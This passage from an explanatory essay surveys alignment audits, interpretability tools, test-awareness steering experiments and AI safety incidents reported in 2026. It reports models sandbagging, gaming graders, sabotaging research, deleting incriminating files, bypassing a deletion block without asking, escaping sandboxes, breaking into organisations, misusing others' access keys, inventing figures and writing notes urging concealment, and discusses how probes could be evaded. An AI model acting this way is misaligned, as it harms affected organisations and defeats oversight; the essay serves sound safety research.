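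The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time through ordinary chat and between 51.6% and 58.0% of the time with the best tools. Those tools had another model write many varied openings for the flawed model to continue, and none of them uses the flawed model's internals.

Five tools used the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, these tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference for models that had learned from conversations, and lowered success by more than three percentage points after the harsher training. Averaged over all four groups of models, they changed the success rate by less than half a point. Much of this poor result came from one tool meant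 to make the model more honest, which made models admit to faults they did not have and lowered success to 22.3%. Without it, the average gain would have been about three points, still far less than with the best questioning tools.

Sparse autoencoders did help with some flaws. For a model that opposed AI regulation, they raised the number of successful investigations from one to eight out of 16, but two of the questioning tools reached 15. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder accurately showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and did not form the hypothesis that the model was cheating.

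These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's earlier finding that interpretability tools were key, but the earlier agents could also search the training data, which AuditBench did not allow, and they faced only one flaw. A stronger agent might make better use of the tools than Claude Haiku 4.5, the fairly small model that Sheshadri and colleagues used.

Sam Marks, who helped lead the 2025 experiment, supports this kind of measurement in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025). Richard Ngo replied that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with older ones. His objection is a reason not to abandon interpretability because of one benchmark, but an auditor choosing a tool today still needs to know how often it works.

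### Traces of the training

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that other training had altered for a narrow purpose, such as teaching false facts about baking. They gave the original and altered models the same unrelated web text and calculated

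*d* = average of (*h* after training − *h* before training),

where *h* is the list of activations in a middle layer at one of the first five tokens. If training affected only conversations about baking, *d* should contain nothing about baking. Yet when the researchers added a multiple of *d* to the altered model's activations, it wrote text like its training data whatever they had asked.

An agent that had this information and could ask five questions identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but lacked the information. This is the clearest success for examining a model's internals, although the comparison was with ordinary questions rather than the stronger questioning tools in AuditBench.

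The method may work much less well on real flaws. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. They think the traces arise because all the examples in a narrow set have something in common, so the model learns to represent that shared feature all the time. When they added an equal amount of unrelated text to the training, their agents no longer identified the aim reliably. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft, where they didn't mix unrelated conversations into the training for two kinds of secret. Looking inside the models then seemed unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

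Researchers can make planted flaws more realistic by adding extra training text, but this sometimes also makes a model learn the flaw less well. Minder and colleagues still favour tests on models with planted flaws if the training is more varied. The AuditBench results fit their explanation, since examining a model's internals helped most with models trained on documents about a single behaviour. But questioning the model also worked best on those models, so narrow training may make a flaw easier to find with either method.

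Some real flaws might be easier to find than planted ones. A model that plans to deceive its developers may write down its reasoning, where an auditor can read it, while a model trained directly to behave badly may have no such reasoning.

### Audits that include sound models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told this. This is fair for comparing tools, because every tool has the same advantage. But a real auditor first has to decide whether anything is wrong, and a tool that makes every model look suspicious would be useless for that.

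In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere prepared two sandbagging models and three sound ones. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than a model can, which might hide a dangerous ability. The researchers gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models, read their answers and use probes for deception. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

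| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | sound | 95% | 95% |
| Oak | sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Cedar | sandbagging | 25% | 96% |

After the first phase, the auditors suspected every model except Cedar and wrote that it was the only one fit for release. The probes had done better than questioning, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. In the second phase, Cedar improved sharply after training on a single correct answer, which exposed its sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the hacking task where Oak was sandbagging, and wrongly became less suspicious of Oak.

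The other team had designed the harmless habits to cause false alarms, so ordinary models without a flaw might cause fewer. A later audit, which relied on conversations and the models' written reasoning, went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two that had no such training. An agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher with two hours to review the evidence classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right about once in 32 attempts.

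The agent's summary exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but they got lost among thousands of others. The task was also fairly easy, because the saboteurs had not learned to hide their sabotage. Even so, the models without a planted flaw looked somewhat suspicious, and one had given a false report when asked to monitor another system.

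### What a clean audit is worth

The value of an audit depends on how often it finds a flaw, how often it flags a sound model, and how common flaws are. Suppose that 5% of models have a serious hidden flaw, and that an audit finds 60% of these flaws, slightly better than the best AuditBench tool, but also flags 10% of sound models. Of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed, and the audit flags 30 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound models. Only 30 of the 125 flagged models (24%) are therefore flawed, as are 20 of the 875 that pass (2.3%). The table shows how these results change when one rate varies at a time.

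| Models with a flaw | Flaws found | Sound models flagged | Flawed among those flagged | Flawed among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 76% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much more informative but hardly changes the value of a clean result. That value depends mainly on how many flaws the audit misses. In AuditBench, tools had an average success rate of only 22.2% on the hardest group of models. At about that rate, a clean audit lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 4.5%. None of these rates is known for real models, and the two audits that included sound models had only five in total.

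Marks told VentureBeat that if the best auditors fail to find a hidden goal, this will provide "some assurance". Several audits provide more assurance only if they tend to miss different flaws. In the first example, two independent audits would together miss 16% of flaws, and about 1% of the models that passed both would be flawed. But repeating an audit does little to reveal a flaw that the method nearly always misses. The AuditBench agent, using ordinary chat, noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but for one of the models it noticed opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16.

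An alarm is more useful when auditors can check it. They can check a suspicion that a model sabotages code by looking for an example. Sandbagging is harder to confirm, because a model that hides an ability looks much like one that lacks it, and training sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train a model on correct answers to the test before measuring its abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. In their experiments, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but they warn that models that sandbag in pursuit of their own goals may be harder to correct.

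## Interpretability in decisions to release AI models

Developers also use interpretability tools on models they are about to release. Nobody has planted a flaw in these models, so there is no known answer to check the results against. Developers report the results in system cards, which explain how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include methods from mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's researchers needed these methods because the model often recognised that it was being tested in their other evaluations, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret.

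### When a model recognises a test

Anthropic tests its models in invented situations where they could do harm. In one set of 100, the model works for a company and has a chance to act in ways the researchers call misaligned, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct or falsifying records to its own advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did so, but in more than 80% of its answers it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Models that make this remark rarely misbehave, so the result might show only how the model acts when it recognises a test.

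Researchers could discard the answers that mention a test and count the rest. That would leave fewer than 20 of the 100, and it would not help if a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for signs of recognition in the activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the invented situations, the feature they labelled "fake or suspicious content" had grown most in activity, and a feature for machine-generated text was in the top ten. They measured both features on the description of the situation, before the model had written anything, so the features could not reflect the model's own remarks about tests.

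This comparison shows that the features became more active during training, but not that they affect what the model does. To find out, the researchers used steering, in this form:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here *h* is the list of activations at one token, *v* is a direction that may represent being in a test, and α sets how much of it to remove. The researchers did this at every token. Ten of their directions were autoencoder features. They calculated four more from pairs of sentences, for example

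*v* = *h*("The following is a fictional scenario.") − *h*("The following is a real scenario."),

with both sets of activations taken from the last token. Removing this direction should move the model towards the state it is in when it reads about something real. The researchers chose α by trial and error, making it as large as they could without garbling the answers.

As a control, the researchers removed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. If any large disturbance made the model misbehave, removing these features would have done so too. They also had the model always choose its most probable next token, so any change in its answers came from the steering.

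Removing any of the 14 directions made remarks about tests rarer, and removing some also led to misaligned actions, in up to 8 or 9 of the 100 situations. Removing the random features reduced the remarks less and led to no misaligned actions. The researchers repeated the experiment on two other tests, one for research sabotage and one for financial crime. The table compares the results with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

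| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misaligned without steering | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented situations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

In one situation, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. After steering, it deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can influence a model even when its answer shows no sign of that recognition. Anthropic concluded that such recognition accounts for some, but not all, of the new model's better behaviour.

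### How far the steering result goes

Behavioural tests alone would have shown that the model noticed when it was being tested, and that it did so more often as training went on. To find out from such tests how it would behave when it did not notice, Anthropic would have needed a test the model could not recognise. The steering experiment let Anthropic estimate that behaviour using tests it already had.

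The estimate is rough. The random features used as a control matched the other autoencoder features in strength, but the directions calculated from pairs of sentences varied in strength, so the control is less informative about them. A direction may also represent more than one thing. A feature for suspicious content could help a model notice manipulation, so removing it could make the model more gullible in real conversations as well as in tests. In longer automated audits, removing this feature mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions, which fits this explanation. Anthropic's researchers could not rule out that their directions represented something ethical as well as recognition of tests, though they thought it unlikely because the paired sentences do not mention good or bad conduct. They also thought steering might have impaired the model's reasoning.

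They then checked whether the features mattered when nobody interfered with the model. They used 1,000 answers from an earlier version, because the final one mentioned being tested too often. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The features therefore probably play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but most of the variation has other causes.

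The figure of 8 or 9% also doesn't predict the rate in real use, because the situations were artificial and closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training. The result is better evidence about the test than about the model, since it shows that a score of zero could not be taken at face value.

Anthropic chose the level of protection at release by testing capabilities, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Misbehaviour under steering would not have changed the results of those tests. The steering experiment contributed to a separate judgement, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very likely one of the most trustworthy systems anyone had released. Anthropic added that the science behind such assessments was "extremely nascent".

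### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic continued to examine activations in 2026. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated system that monitored transcripts during training using autoencoder features for deception, distress and cheating on tasks. Someone with enough time could have found the same transcripts by reading them all. The features helped the researchers decide which transcripts to read, and for that they only needed to be associated with what the researchers were looking for.

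The case for internal evidence was stronger with Claude Opus 4.7, released that April. According to All Things How, fewer than 1% of the transcripts in its main behavioural audit mentioned an evaluation, so the transcripts alone would have given little reason to worry that the model recognised tests. But when the researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of a test, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that this needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes the company's rating of the overall risk from misalignment as "very low" for both Opus 4.7 and its successor, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

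Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a newer tool called a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short text description. The researchers gave these descriptions to a Claude model acting as an investigator and told it to look for places where they conflicted with Opus 5's written reasoning or contained information missing from it. They ran the investigator on transcripts that other monitors had flagged, then grouped the findings.

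In one transcript, the model was auditing expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap, but its final answer gave the double-counted total without the note. When it made this decision, the descriptions included "the grader likely won't care", although nobody had mentioned a grader. A careful reader would have caught the missing note without any tool, but the descriptions add a possible reason for the omission, which affects how to fix it. Anthropic could correct carelessness with more practice on similar tasks, but if the model is working out what a grader will check, more graded practice might make the problem worse.

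In another transcript, a policy blocked the model from deleting rows in a database, and the model used a workaround without asking the user. Here too, the transcript alone showed what the model did, but the descriptions suggested that it was treating the user as having already approved the deletion, which makes the act look more like a mistake than defiance. In a third case, the model was leaving notes for its own future sessions, and the descriptions referred to "self-preservation". No behavioural test would have supported that finding, and it is also the hardest of the three to interpret. The wording was descriptive and expressed no desire to survive, and Anthropic did not consider it a concern in itself.

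These findings have weaknesses that the Sonnet 4.5 experiment did not. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of Opus 5, as did the activations. All the transcripts had already looked suspicious, and Anthropic did not report how often descriptions of graders or self-preservation appear in ordinary ones. An investigator told to look for discrepancies will probably find some, much as people found sensible names for features in networks with random weights. The researchers also did not change the activations to see whether the model would act differently. The descriptions are good leads for further tests, but they do not yet explain what the model did.

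In a behavioural test, the UK's AI Security Institute started Opus 5 partway through a task in which it was already sabotaging safety research. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 attempts (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5. But Opus 5 was also better at recognising tests. When the institute asked it to tell real transcripts from imitations, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 seldom remarked on the institute's tests, which had been made more realistic, but the institute warned that models might act on what they recognise without mentioning it. The lower rate of sabotage could therefore reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests or both, a question that steering had addressed in Sonnet 4.5.

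When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it based its public case mainly on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) cites the model's scores on an automated audit of thousands of simulated scenarios and new tests that include scenarios modelled on real incidents. Outside evaluators also tested the model before release. One of them, METR (2026), examined whether the model would greatly speed up AI research but did not assess its alignment.

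### Alarms at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, mainly uses activations to monitor models while they run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the activations at every token a model produces. If the classifiers detect something worrying, automated investigators examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff must pause serious cases unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In August 2026, OpenAI extended this monitoring to all use of its Astra models with tools, because the models might have critical hacking abilities. The company estimates that the system adds 20% to the computation it monitors.

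OpenAI tested the system on records of an incident in July, in which its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This test favours the system, since OpenAI built it after learning about the incident. A fairer test came in September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. Both tests measured the whole system, so they do not show how much the activation classifiers add to the models that read the reasoning.

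In late September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that could eventually lead to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. They do not cover release, as The Indian Express points out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They recommend that developers track how often a model recognises tests and stop training when the rate passes a set threshold. A threshold of this kind would have given Anthropic's findings on Sonnet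 4.5 and Opus 4.7 a definite role in the decisions to release those models.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use and from there to release. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depends heavily on isolating and monitoring the model. The argument for safety at that stage is that several barriers are unlikely to fail together. A probe that raises reliable alarms can be one of these barriers.

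Google DeepMind's researchers recommended linear probes for monitoring in 2025, and the company has used them in a similar way. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (January 2026) reported that the research it describes had informed the use of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. It also found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones.

### What the incidents can show

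The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 are a rough check on their risk assessments. On 24 July, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5 as "very low", as it had for Claude Fable 5. Six days later, it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In its next system card, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk as "low", one step higher, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

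These break-ins do not show that the "very low" rating was wrong, because the rating refers to catastrophic harm. But they led Anthropic to change it, so its earlier assessments had missed something important. The earlier warning from Opus 4.7's internals did not predict the break-ins, because it concerned deception.

It is also unclear what the incidents show about ordinary use. In a hacking test, the developer asks the model to break into computers, and a configuration error can leave real ones within its reach. The model might then attack them because it mistakes them for part of the test. Researchers worried that Sonnet 4.5 would behave better when it recognised a test, but here recognising a test could make a model behave worse. In that case, suppressing this recognition might have reduced the harm, and the steering experiment would have made the model look worse than it is in real use.

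OpenAI had clearer evidence that its pre-deployment tests had missed some failures. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how these failures appeared when OpenAI's staff used a model for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. Because the failures occurred in internal use, they cannot be attributed to an artificial test environment.

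In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents. In one, described in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model used other people's exposed access keys without permission to look for earnings figures, then invented the figures when it could not find them. OpenAI warned that individual reports should not be taken as a measure of how often its models misbehave, but it did give rates for one behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that 2.15% of the summaries GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for itself during training contained instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct, compared with 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. This looks like an improvement, and OpenAI's staff could see it in the models' writing, but the rate would also have fallen if Astra had learned to conceal more subtly.

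Rare behaviour is hard to find before release, whatever the method. Anthropic's monitors caught Opus 5 trying to get around restrictions, such as limits on network access, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses they checked. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary tasks would have about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Reading activations does not solve this problem, because a model's activations may show no trace of misbehaviour when it is not misbehaving.

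The incidents therefore show that the assessments missed some real behaviour, but they do not show whether better interpretability would have caught it. Developers could investigate this with the records they already have by giving assessors activations from just before each incident, mixed with activations from similar tasks that went well, and asking them to identify the ones that preceded incidents. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident was a step in this direction, although a useful comparison would also have to count false alarms on harmless tasks.

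### Does trust require an explanation?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued for using interpretability to check models. He compared it to a medical scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and he wanted it to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Neel Nanda disputed such hopes the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that researchers can't rule out deception unless they are confident they have missed nothing, and that their tools miss a great deal. Behavioural tests are unreliable too, so he favoured using interpretability as one of several layers of evidence.

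The system cards fit Nanda's position better so far. When Anthropic compared versions of Sonnet 4.5, it found none related to deception or secrecy among the features it found had changed in training, but its researchers wrote that this did not rule out deception. The experiments with artificial data suggest that they were right to be cautious, since most autoencoders missed nearly all the rare features. Interpretability can still be worth using as a modest extra safeguard. If it finds one in five of the dangerous models that pass every behavioural test, it removes a fifth of the remaining risk, though a developer who treats a clean result as proof of safety could add more risk than that by relaxing other precautions.

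Kästner and Crook hold that safety requires understanding how a model is organised, while London's argument about medical models supports careful testing. The case of Sonnet 4.5 shows a weakness in relying on tests alone. The model may have misbehaved less because it could recognise the test, much as fewer of the asthmatic pneumonia patients had died because they received intensive care, so more tests of the same kind would have repeated the error.

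But Anthropic did not need a full explanation to discover that its test made the model look better than it was. Its researchers changed something inside the model and compared the results with a control. They wrote that they did not yet understand the mechanism by which recognising a test affects behaviour. An explanation would matter more if they wanted to predict how the model would behave in situations unlike any they had tried.

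Even a correct explanation of one model may not hold for the next version. Anthropic found that steering with the same directions led to misaligned actions much more often in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final model, and in some cases more often than in Claude Sonnet 4. The two versions of Sonnet 4.5 came from the same training run, so a new model could differ more. Medicine faces the same problem when applying results from rats to people, but an AI developer can easily repeat the experiment on every new version. The findings on Opus 5 came largely from an early version, so Anthropic would have to repeat the analysis on the released model to know whether they still apply.

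An explanation of a model can also become out of date when developers use it in training. OpenAI's guidelines recommend not showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to the programs that grade it during training, because the model could learn to hide misconduct from anyone who reads that reasoning. The same precaution makes sense for activations. If developers reward a model when a probe classifies it as honest, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to represent dishonesty in a way the probe cannot detect.
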